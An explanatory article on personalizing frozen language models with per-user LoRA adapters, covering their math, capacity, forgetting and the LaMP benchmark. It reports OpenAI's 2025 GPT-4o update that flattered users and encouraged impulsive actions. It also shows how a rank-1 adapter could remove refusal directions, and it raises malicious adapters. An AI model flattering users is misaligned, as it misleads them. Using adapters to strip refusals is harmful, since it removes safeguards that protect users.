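# Per-user and per-organization adapters on frozen language models

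## Ways to personalize a model without retraining all of it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It makes each prediction by combining the input with its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. A company that offers such a model usually runs one set of weights for many customers, who want different things from it. An adapter is one way to give each customer their own version. It is a small set of additional weights, trained on the data of one person or organization and attached to the shared model, whose original weights don't change.

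### How a model gets its weights, and why they then stay fixed

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text and an optimization procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant.

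Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, using far less data than pretraining. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Safety behaviour, especially the refusal of harmful requests, comes largely from this stage. It is not stored in a separate part of the model, and later training can weaken it.

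Any further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset goes by the name of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and so yields a second model as large as the first. For a customer who wants to personalize, the base model is the finished shared model, post-training included. (OpenAI uses the same term for an earlier stage, the model fresh out of pretraining.)

Providers normally freeze a model's weights once it is in service, so no training changes them while customers use it. *SoftModel* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative, describes this practice as almost universal. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises developers who build on its Claude models that the weights and configuration behind a given model ID never change, and that improved versions ship under new IDs. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model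 can still change, and Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

One reason to freeze a model is to prevent forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge through later training. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) describes a typical case in which a team fine-tunes a deployed model to fix its mathematics. The model improves at mathematics but gets subtly worse at creative writing, code and much else. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one list of numbers, so training it on a new skill changes numbers that its old skills also depend on.

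Testing is another reason to keep the weights fixed. While in use, a model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights and must be redone if the weights change. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main constraint on continual learning in deployment. They have a reason to emphasize it, since they are introducing a method meant to avoid it. But in *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company selling a quite different remedy, also list a new evaluation and safety cycle among the burdens of every update, along with training infrastructure and the risk of forgetting.

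### An email assistant for many firms

Suppose a company sells several hundred firms an email assistant that runs on a model with 8 billion parameters. An employee types "tell Omar the samples will be late" and gets a draft. She wants the draft to sound like her, and her firm wants every client message to use the current product names and never promise a delivery date. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar email assistant built on Llama-3-8B and other small open models, but it serves one person and can run on that person's laptop.

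The company could fully fine-tune a separate copy of the model for every customer. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes about 16 gigabytes, so copies for ten thousand employees would take 160 terabytes. Four other options avoid making full copies.

The simplest way to personalize a model is to put instructions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The firm's rule about delivery dates fits there in a sentence, as do the employee's name, job and usual greeting. This changes only text, so an instruction affects only the requests that include it, and deleting it undoes it from the next request on. Software can also write part of the prompt. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes systems that condense a user's history into a short profile and add it to each request. Describing the user is not always enough, though. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave a model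 its role as email assistant and the user's name, occupation and address, it wrote well-structured emails with no explicit personalization.

Retrieval lets the model use more material than anyone would want to type into a prompt. The company stores the employee's past emails, or the firm's price lists and policies, and for each request a search program adds the relevant passages to the prompt. If she has written to Omar about the samples before, the prompt now includes that email. The weights again stay the same, and removing a document from the store keeps it out of later drafts. A private archive of sent mail affects only one person's drafts, but a mistake in the firm's shared policy folder can appear in everyone's. Retrieval seems weaker on style. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that it supplied personal details but largely failed to reproduce a user's manner of writing.

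The stored text can also grow as the system works. Tablan and colleagues paired a frozen model with a memory where the system writes a short rule after each task about what worked or failed. They tested it on 97 simulated customer conversations in banking, with four attempts at each, against a system that could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The success rate with memory was 1.6 times the comparison system's when the only feedback was whether each attempt was right or wrong, and 2.6 times when the system also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. This shows that a system can improve with use while its model's weights stay frozen, but the gains came from repeating the same tasks, sometimes after receiving the solution, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar ones.

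An adapter does change weights, but only new ones. The company trains a small set of them on the employee's sent mail, or on correspondence that the firm has approved, and the base model stays frozen. When her request arrives, the server runs the base model together with her adapter; a colleague's request runs with his, or with none. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library of that name, defines the whole family by two properties, parameter efficiency and modularity. In its notation, training looks for

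$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\}),$$

where Θ is the frozen pretrained weights, Φ the small set that training may change, D the customer's dataset and L a measure of the model's errors on it. The minimization runs over Φ alone.

Adapters for language models go back to *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* by Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), who had in mind cloud services whose customers bring new tasks one after another. They inserted small trainable layers into a frozen BERT model and came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, adding weights equal to 3.6% of the model for each task. These extra layers slow a model down, so in *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead trained corrections to the existing weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. They used "adapter" only for the older layers, but the term now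 commonly includes LoRA, the most widely used method of this kind.

Hu and colleagues calculated that storing a hundred customized versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

The company can undo an adapter by no longer loading it. With LoRA, it can also merge the adapter into the base weights so that the model runs at its normal speed, then subtract the same numbers to recover the original weights. Deleting a user's stored emails is not enough to remove her data if an adapter trained on them remains, because, as Park and colleagues point out, personalized weights may encode sensitive information about the user.

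Another difficulty is that the provider's tests cover the base model without the adapter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own method, which also keeps each update in a separate, removable file. Customers then use a different function from the released model, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the released model's validation carries over to it. The operator can still return to the tested version by removing the update.

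These three options can be combined. Panza, for example, fine-tunes the model on the user's emails, retrieves similar old emails when it writes a new one, and takes an instruction for each message.

The remaining option, continual learning, repeatedly updates the shared weights from new experience after deployment. When the employee corrects a draft, the provider trains the next version of the model on that correction and similar signals from every firm, so the model changes slightly for everyone. Cursor, which makes a code editor, works this way. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses the record of accepted and rejected suggestions to train new versions, which it releases throughout the day. Cursor says most other providers release a new model only every few months. For Composer, another of its models, Cursor reports a new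 version about every five hours.

This improves a product for its users in general, which is not quite personalization. One set of weights cannot by itself write formally for a law firm and casually for a surf shop; the prompt still has to specify whose email it is. A bad update also reaches everyone. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates the risk, although it was a conventional release and not part of a continuous stream of updates. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

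The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights undoes a bad update, but for the email company it would also discard whatever the model had learned from every other firm since those weights were saved. Picking out one employee's contribution would be much harder, because all the updates changed the same weights.

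### Five senses of "bounded"

Calling adapter-based personalization "bounded" can mean at least five things, and a limit in one sense does not guarantee a limit in the others. The term seems natural because an adapter looks well contained compared with continual learning.

1. Size of the trained update. How many numbers may training change, and does a cap on their count also cap what the adapter can learn from the employee's mail?

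2. Cost. What does the company spend to train one adapter per employee, to store them all and to have the right one ready when its owner writes three emails a day?

3. Effect on other customers. If one firm trains a bad adapter, or a malicious one, can another firm notice it in its own drafts, in the speed of the service or in the secrecy of its correspondence?

4. Reversibility. When the firm cancels its contract and the company deletes the adapter, is everything back where it was, including whatever the adapter had absorbed from the firm's data?

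5. Range of behaviour. The employee wanted her greetings and her tone. Which other behaviours can the same training alter, and do they include the refusals that post-training put there?

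## How a low-rank adapter changes a model

A language model does most of its computing by multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. Each token passes through the model as one such list, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model of the size the email company uses. A weight matrix W turns a list x into a new list, Wx. A LoRA adapter leaves W unchanged and adds a correction to Wx.

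### The formula, one matrix at a time

With the adapter attached, the model uses, in place of W,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If W takes $d_{in}$ numbers as input and outputs $d_{out}$ numbers, then A has r rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and B has $d_{out}$ rows and r columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank, r, is small compared with the dimensions of W. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives 32 as the default rank in Tinker, a fine-tuning service, and the Amazon Web Services documentation suggests starting at 16. The scaling factor α is a constant chosen before training.

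A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands those to a full-length output. Each unit of rank pairs one row of A, written $a_i$, with one column of B, written $b_i$, and the whole computation is

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i \cdot x)\,b_i.$$

The dot product $a_i \cdot x$ measures how strongly the input points in the direction $a_i$, and the adapter adds $b_i$, scaled by that amount, to the output. In the email assistant, one unit might respond to the start of a message and push the draft towards "Hi Omar" and away from "Dear Mr Haddad". But training finds the directions, and they need not have a meaning anyone could name.

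Before training, the software fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the error signal that adjusts each one passes through the other. With only B at zero, the first training step changes B, and A starts to change after that.

Training adjusts only A and B. W is used in the calculation but isn't updated. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to carry the error back to the previous layer, and N² to compute the update to W. LoRA skips the last N² and adds 6Nr for the two thin matrices, for a total that Thinking Machines puts at slightly more than two-thirds of the multiplications in full fine-tuning. LoRA also saves memory, because the optimizer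 stores extra data for every weight it trains. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and measured a 25% speed-up. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that standard implementations of LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at a fixed batch size, the number of examples used for each update.

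Dividing by r in the formula turns the sum over units into an average, so a higher rank doesn't make the first updates larger. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the early learning curves at different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting.

Once training ends, the operator can merge the adapter into the model, replacing W with W', to avoid any slowdown. But each adapted matrix then works for only one customer, and, as Hu and colleagues point out, requests from different customers cannot easily share a batch. The operator can instead keep A and B separate, compute Wx the same way for everyone, and add each person's correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the correction adds 131,072 multiplications to the 16.8 million needed for Wx, an increase of less than 1%. AWS lists the reuse of one base model with many adapters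 as one reason to leave them unmerged. This suits a company with ten thousand employees who each write a few emails a day. Merging makes more sense for a single customer with enough traffic to keep a copy of the model busy.

### Counting the weights

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each has an attention part, where a token draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on this family, lists a feed-forward width of 14,336 and 32 attention heads, but only 8 key and value heads. Each head has 128 numbers, according to a copy of the configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the key and value matrices each output 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers instead of the 4,096 they would output with 32 heads.

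For every unit of rank, an adapter needs one row of A and one column of B, or $d_{in} + d_{out}$ weights. Each layer has seven matrices to adapt:

| Matrix | Numbers in | Numbers out | Adapter weights per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
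| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| **One layer** | | | **81,920** |

Over 32 layers this comes to 2.62 million weights per unit of rank. At rank 16 the adapter has 41.9 million weights, or about 84 megabytes at two bytes each. That is about half a percent of the size of the model, which has 8.03 billion weights according to the table of open-model dimensions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

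The number of adapter weights grows in proportion to rank, reaching 671 million at rank 256, more than 8% of the model. Thinking Machines gives about 700 million for that rank. The two figures would match if Thinking Machines also counted an adapter on the matrix that converts the last layer's output into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

How well an adapter learns depends on which matrices it modifies, as well as on its total number of weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines later found that attention-only adapters learned less well than feed-forward adapters with about as many weights. The attention-only adapters had rank 256 and 0.25 billion weights, while the feed-forward adapters had rank 128 and 0.24 billion. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit.

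### How much an adapter can learn

The number of trained weights limits how much an adapter can learn. To find that limit, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 models and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. The main supervised experiments made a single pass through each of two datasets, one of instructions and answers and the other of worked reasoning. For each condition, the researchers tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and measured the models' error at predicting the text.

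High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then learned less efficiently, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, whatever the rank, apparently because a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. This may matter little in practice, since full fine-tuning also did best at small batch sizes.

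Thinking Machines sells LoRA fine-tuning through Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this result. According to its documentation, a very rough rule for supervised training is that LoRA should work well if the adapter has at least as many weights as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. An employee who has sent 2,000 emails of 150 tokens has written 300,000 tokens. A rank-1 adapter has 2.62 million weights, almost nine times as many. At rank 16, the rule would allow about 280,000 such emails, a limit that a large firm might reach but one person is unlikely to.

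A similar estimate suggests that an adapter has room to memorize her mail. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about two bits per weight, and it estimates that typical training text contains around one bit of information per token. On those figures, a rank-16 adapter could hold 280 times her 300,000 tokens. The two-bit figure comes from long training on artificial data, and an adapter may not reach it, but the margin is wide enough that the adapter's limited size does little to protect her privacy.

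Biderman and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of LoRA the year before. They trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on programming and mathematics at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and in these LoRA never caught up with full fine-tuning. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, LoRA at rank 256 reached 22.4% after 20 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning had scored about the same after 4 billion and later reached 26.3%. This fits a capacity limit, since 20 billion is far more than the number of weights in any of these adapters.

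Their other runs used questions with answers, which is closer to what a customer would do. In programming, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes through the data, while rank 256 reached 49.8%, level with the best full fine-tuning result of 49.7%. In mathematics, rank 64 was nearly enough. On a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning. The programming result fits the rule of thumb poorly, because that dataset had 73 million tokens and a rank-64 adapter on a model of this size has roughly 160 million weights, which should have been more than enough. Biderman and colleagues suggest that programming differs more from the model's pretraining data than English mathematics problems do. If so, the rank a customer needs depends on more than the number of tokens, and an assistant that writes ordinary business English is a comparatively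 easy case.

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depend heavily on the learning rate. In sweeps over 14 models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, though it has no adequate theory of why. A team that switches to LoRA and keeps its old rate will therefore conclude that LoRA works poorly. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA averaged 55.23 on a standard set of language tasks at the lowest rate tried and 79.66 at a higher one. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine supposedly improved versions, and found that their peak performance differed by only 1–2%.

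Setting the learning rates in a tenfold ratio doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because both can be too high. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the methods at classifying prompts for safety, with 15 runs of each and LoRA's preset rate ten times full fine-tuning's. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. But both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rates. The preset rates lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points, more than the gap between the methods, and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

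### Why reinforcement learning needs so few weights

With reinforcement learning, even rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve mathematics problems. The model got a reward for each correct answer. The researchers had expected this result because they calculated that such training provides little information. In supervised training, the model learns something from every token of the example answer. In the type of reinforcement learning they used, an answer of perhaps thousands of tokens gets a single score, which carries about one bit if it only marks the answer right or wrong. They trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to absorb, and a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights to store them in.

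Hugging Face repeated the experiment in its documentation for TRL, a training library. Over 500 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model, rewards with a rank-1 adapter tracked those with full fine-tuning. The argument applies only to methods that learn from one score per attempt. A system that also learned to predict its users' replies could learn far more from each conversation.

Some tasks may need far fewer than 3 million trained weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) designed an adapter with as few as one trained number. Their method takes the strongest directions in each weight matrix and fixes some random ways of recombining them. It trains only a few numbers, shared among many matrices, that set how much of each recombination to add. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5 7B reached 91% on grade-school mathematics problems.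 The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from another paper. In the same table, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks is 40.3 without training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning.

Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83% on the grade-school problems, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that a model trained on example answers has to store both what matters for the task and much that doesn't, such as wording, because the examples don't separate the two, whereas a reward does.

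Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the base model. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed more trained parameters for the same task. Other evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the rank-1 part of the updates from full reinforcement learning was enough to recover the trained model's way of reasoning, by changing a small set of critical tokens. Supervised training can have a similar effect when its examples demonstrate a way of working. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 adapter trained on another model's written reasoning gave a 32-billion-parameter model 73–90%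 of the improvement that full fine-tuning brought on reasoning benchmarks.

Capping the number of trained weights therefore limits how much new information an adapter can hold much more than it limits how far the adapter can change the model's behavior. Twenty-six bytes, too few to store one line of the employee's mail, changed how a model handles a whole class of problems.

### What the two kinds of update do inside a matrix

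Two models can score the same on a task even if fine-tuning changed them in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models trained by the two methods using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. They took the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix and looked for counterparts in the same matrix before fine-tuning.

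After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong direction had a close counterpart, so training had slightly adjusted what was there. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled nothing in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original direction $x_i$ stays below a chosen threshold ε:

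$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon.$$

In Llama 2 7B, adapters had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

Intruders cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. When they instead weakened original directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. So the task hardly needed the intruders' extra strength, which had harmed the model's other abilities.

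LoRA still usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. After the programming question-and-answer training, Biderman and colleagues found that the rank-64 model averaged 50.9% on tests of common sense and general science, while the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%. After training on mathematics, however, the rank-256 model forgot nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one. Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed LoRA's advantage in models that scored equally on the new task, so LoRA does not forget less only because it learns less. But at high learning rates, the LoRA models developed many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model, with no gain in accuracy. Freezing the base weights does not prevent this loss, because the employee's drafts come from the base model and the adapter together. Removing the adapter reverses the loss, at least until a company merges one adapter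 after another into the same model.

### Rank does not limit the size of the change

It is tempting to read "low-rank" as "small". The rank of an update counts how many independent directions it uses. The size of the update in each direction is a separate matter, and a case with two dimensions is enough to show it. Take W to be the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, and let the adapter have rank 1, with α = 1, b = (0, −2) and a = (0, 1). Then

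$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (3, 5) now comes out as (3, −5). The adapter has reversed the second direction and left the first unchanged, using an update of rank 1, the lowest possible. If training had instead multiplied W by 1.01, the update would have rank 2, the highest possible here, but would change each output by only 1%.

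The same construction works in a matrix of any size. Pick any direction u of length 1 in the output of W, and set $b = -2u$ and $a = W^{\top}u$. The new matrix is

$$W' = W - 2uu^{\top}W,$$

and whatever W used to put out along u, W' puts out with the opposite sign. With −1 in place of −2, the output along u disappears. In a 4,096-dimensional space, this leaves 4,095 dimensions of the output exactly as they were, which is little comfort if the remaining one mattered. If the refusal of harmful requests depends on a few directions, a rank-1 adapter is large enough to remove it.

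A rank-1 update can change an input of length 1 by at most α times the length of a times the length of b. The formula sets no upper limit on any of the three. A small α does not guarantee a small change, because training can compensate with larger entries in A and B. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained some adapters with α fixed at 8 and others with α at twice the rank. At high ranks, the fixed setting multiplies BA by a much smaller number, yet the models trained with it had more intruder dimensions and forgot more at the same accuracy.

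Full fine-tuning, by contrast, tends to make small changes of high rank. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from those of a model they had fully fine-tuned for programming, and the difference had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA adapter. Yet the overall pattern of strengths in each matrix had barely changed, and adding faint random noise to the weights produces a similar pattern. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the task needed a high rank, but it does show that LoRA is not a milder form of full fine-tuning. LoRA has to fit whatever it learns into fewer directions, and it can change the weights much more along each of them.

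The low rank also applies to each matrix separately, and Llama 3.1 8B has 224 of them to adapt. Nonlinear operations lie between these matrices, so the combined effect on the model's answer need not stay within 16 directions or any other small number. The formula has no condition about subject matter, so the employee's adapter acts on every token of every request that the server runs with it. At a given matrix, an input gets no correction only if it has no component along any of the rows of A. Those rows were trained only to reduce errors on her emails, and unrelated inputs may also have components along them.

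An operator who wants to limit the size of the change has to do so directly, most simply by adding a training penalty that grows with the size of (α/r)BA. Such a limit may be worth having, because *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024), a theoretical study of a simplified model, suggests that forgetting sets in abruptly once the update passes a certain size. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) refines the penalty by estimating which changes would most damage the base model's existing abilities and penalizing those more heavily. In its experiments, plain LoRA lost substantial ability outside the new task, and the refined penalty prevented roughly 4 percentage points of that loss. A stronger penalty preserved more but made the adapter learn less, or learn more slowly. The estimate also needs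 sample data that represents the abilities to be kept, and the method protected them better when that sample was broader.

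## Training an adapter on one person's history

An adapter has ample capacity for the employee's mail, but her mailbox must first be turned into training data. Supervised training needs each input paired with the output the model should give, and a folder of sent mail contains only outputs.

### From past behaviour to training pairs

Some histories already come in pairs. A shopper's review has a star rating attached, and a journalist's article has a headline. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, set out a procedure that later papers use as a baseline. They collect what a user did before a given date, treat each item as an input x and an output y, and train that user's adapter $\Phi_u$ to make the outputs more likely:

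$$\Phi_u^* = \arg\min_{\Phi_u} \; -\sum_{(x,y)\in H_u}\log p(y\mid x;\,\Theta,\Phi_u).$$

Here $H_u$ is the user's history and Θ is the set of frozen weights. Only the tokens of y count towards the loss, so when the adapter trains on a long review, the loss comes from a single token, the number of stars.

Old tweets aren't paired with inputs, so Tan and colleagues train the adapter to predict each next token of the tweets, as in pretraining. The email company could do the same with old emails, or it could have a language model write an instruction that might have led to each one.

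Training on pairs of inputs and outputs takes more work, but it can help a great deal. In one test, the model had to choose the tag that a particular user would give a film, and it got 47.8% right without personalization. Adapters trained only on descriptions of the films in the user's history reached 48.6%, and those trained only on the tags reached 49.9%. Training on descriptions and tags together raised accuracy to 60.0%. The adapter apparently needed examples of which films this user calls a dark comedy. For the titles of scholarly papers, the format mattered less, and training on either half of the pairs alone gave up to half of the gain.

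The training prompt can also include items retrieved from the same history. The search covers only what the user did before the target item, since otherwise the prompt could contain the answer.

### The LaMP benchmark

Most of this research relies on LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark from 2023. Each question comes with one user's history, and the correct answer is what that user chose or wrote.

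| Task | The model receives | It must produce | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | A paper's title and two possible references | The reference its author cited | Accuracy, F1 |
| News categorization | An article by the user | One of 15 categories | Accuracy, F1 |
| Movie tagging | A film description | One of 15 tags | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | The text of a review | 1 to 5 stars | MAE, RMSE |
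| News headlines | An article | The author's headline | ROUGE |
| Scholarly titles | An abstract | The author's title | ROUGE |
| Email subjects | An email | The sender's subject line | ROUGE |
| Tweet paraphrasing | A plain version of a tweet | The tweet as the user wrote it | ROUGE |

The email task is the closest to the assistant in the example, but its data is private, and most papers leave it out.

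For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A model that ignores rare tags can therefore have good accuracy but a poor F1. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference in stars between the predicted and actual ratings. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference, so large misses count for more.

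ROUGE measures how much the model's output overlaps with the user's own text. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the employee wrote "The samples will be late" and the model produces "The samples will not be late". All five of her words appear in the output in the same order, and they make up five of its six words. Both measures therefore come to about 0.91 out of 1, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings.

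### One adapter for each user

Tan and colleagues call their method One PEFT Per User, where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes adapters. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each task, using data from everyone outside the test group, and merged the result into the model. They then attached each personal adapter to a model that had already learned the task, such as tagging films or writing headlines. Each adapter had rank 8 and about 4.2 million weights, and modified only the query and value matrices.

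The test group for each task was the 100 users with the longest histories, which averaged from 56 items in movie tagging to 960 in product rating. The table compares the model without personalization, the model with four retrieved items in the prompt, the adapter alone, and the adapter with four retrieved items. For rating error, lower is better.

| Task and measure | No personalization | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
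|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product ratings, MAE | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

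The adapter improved on the unpersonalized model in all seven rows, but retrieval alone beat the adapter alone in five. Combining the two was best in six. The exception was product rating, plausibly because a person's rating habits show up across hundreds of reviews, while four retrieved reviews can be misleading.

Some of these differences depend on very few answers. The citation test had 123 questions, so the adapter's gain from 65.9% to 68.3% means 84 correct answers instead of 81. In product rating, the total error over 112 reviews fell from 25 stars to 20. Tan and colleagues mark both gains as significant, but the film result is more trustworthy because it comes from about 3,300 questions.

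The adapter had a clearer advantage when nothing in the history resembled the question. To simulate a user whose interests have moved on, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 items in each history that were least similar to the current question. For scholarly titles, retrieving one item scored 0.475, about the same as no personalization, while the adapter scored 0.493. An adapter learns from the whole history, so it doesn't need to find a close match.

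Tan and colleagues also compared the finished adapters and found cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. Different people's adapters might learn much the same thing, or the similarity might come from a shared starting point, because the figure averages over the A and B matrices. If every adapter started from the same random A and training barely changed it, the A matrices alone would produce a similarity of about 0.5.

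### Adapters assembled from other people's

A new employee with ten sent emails provides little training data for this method. *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), short for "merge-then-adapt", starts such a user from other people's adapters. The method has three stages.

The first stage builds a bank of adapters. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes every item in every user's history, and the average of a user's lists represents that user. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the users into groups. Li and colleagues take the user with the longest history in each group, whom they call an anchor, and train an ordinary adapter on that history. The number of adapters is fixed, however many users the service has.

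In the second stage, the system compares the new user's history with those of the anchors and picks the K most similar, normally two. It then combines their adapters, weighting each by its similarity to the new user:

$$\Phi_u^{\text{merged}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,\Phi_{s_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\text{sim}(u,s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{sim}(u,s_j)}.$$

Anchors with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Read literally, the formula averages the thin matrices and not their products, and this makes a difference. Multiplying out two merged adapters gives

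$$(\alpha_1B_1+\alpha_2B_2)(\alpha_1A_1+\alpha_2A_2)=\alpha_1^2B_1A_1+\alpha_2^2B_2A_2+\alpha_1\alpha_2(B_1A_2+B_2A_1).$$

The last term pairs one anchor's B with the other's A, a combination that never occurred in either anchor's training. Only a test can show whether the result behaves like a blend of the two people.

The third stage adds the merged adapter to the base weights, freezes the combined weights, and trains a new rank-4 adapter on the user's few items. This adapter only has to learn how the user differs from the blend of anchors.

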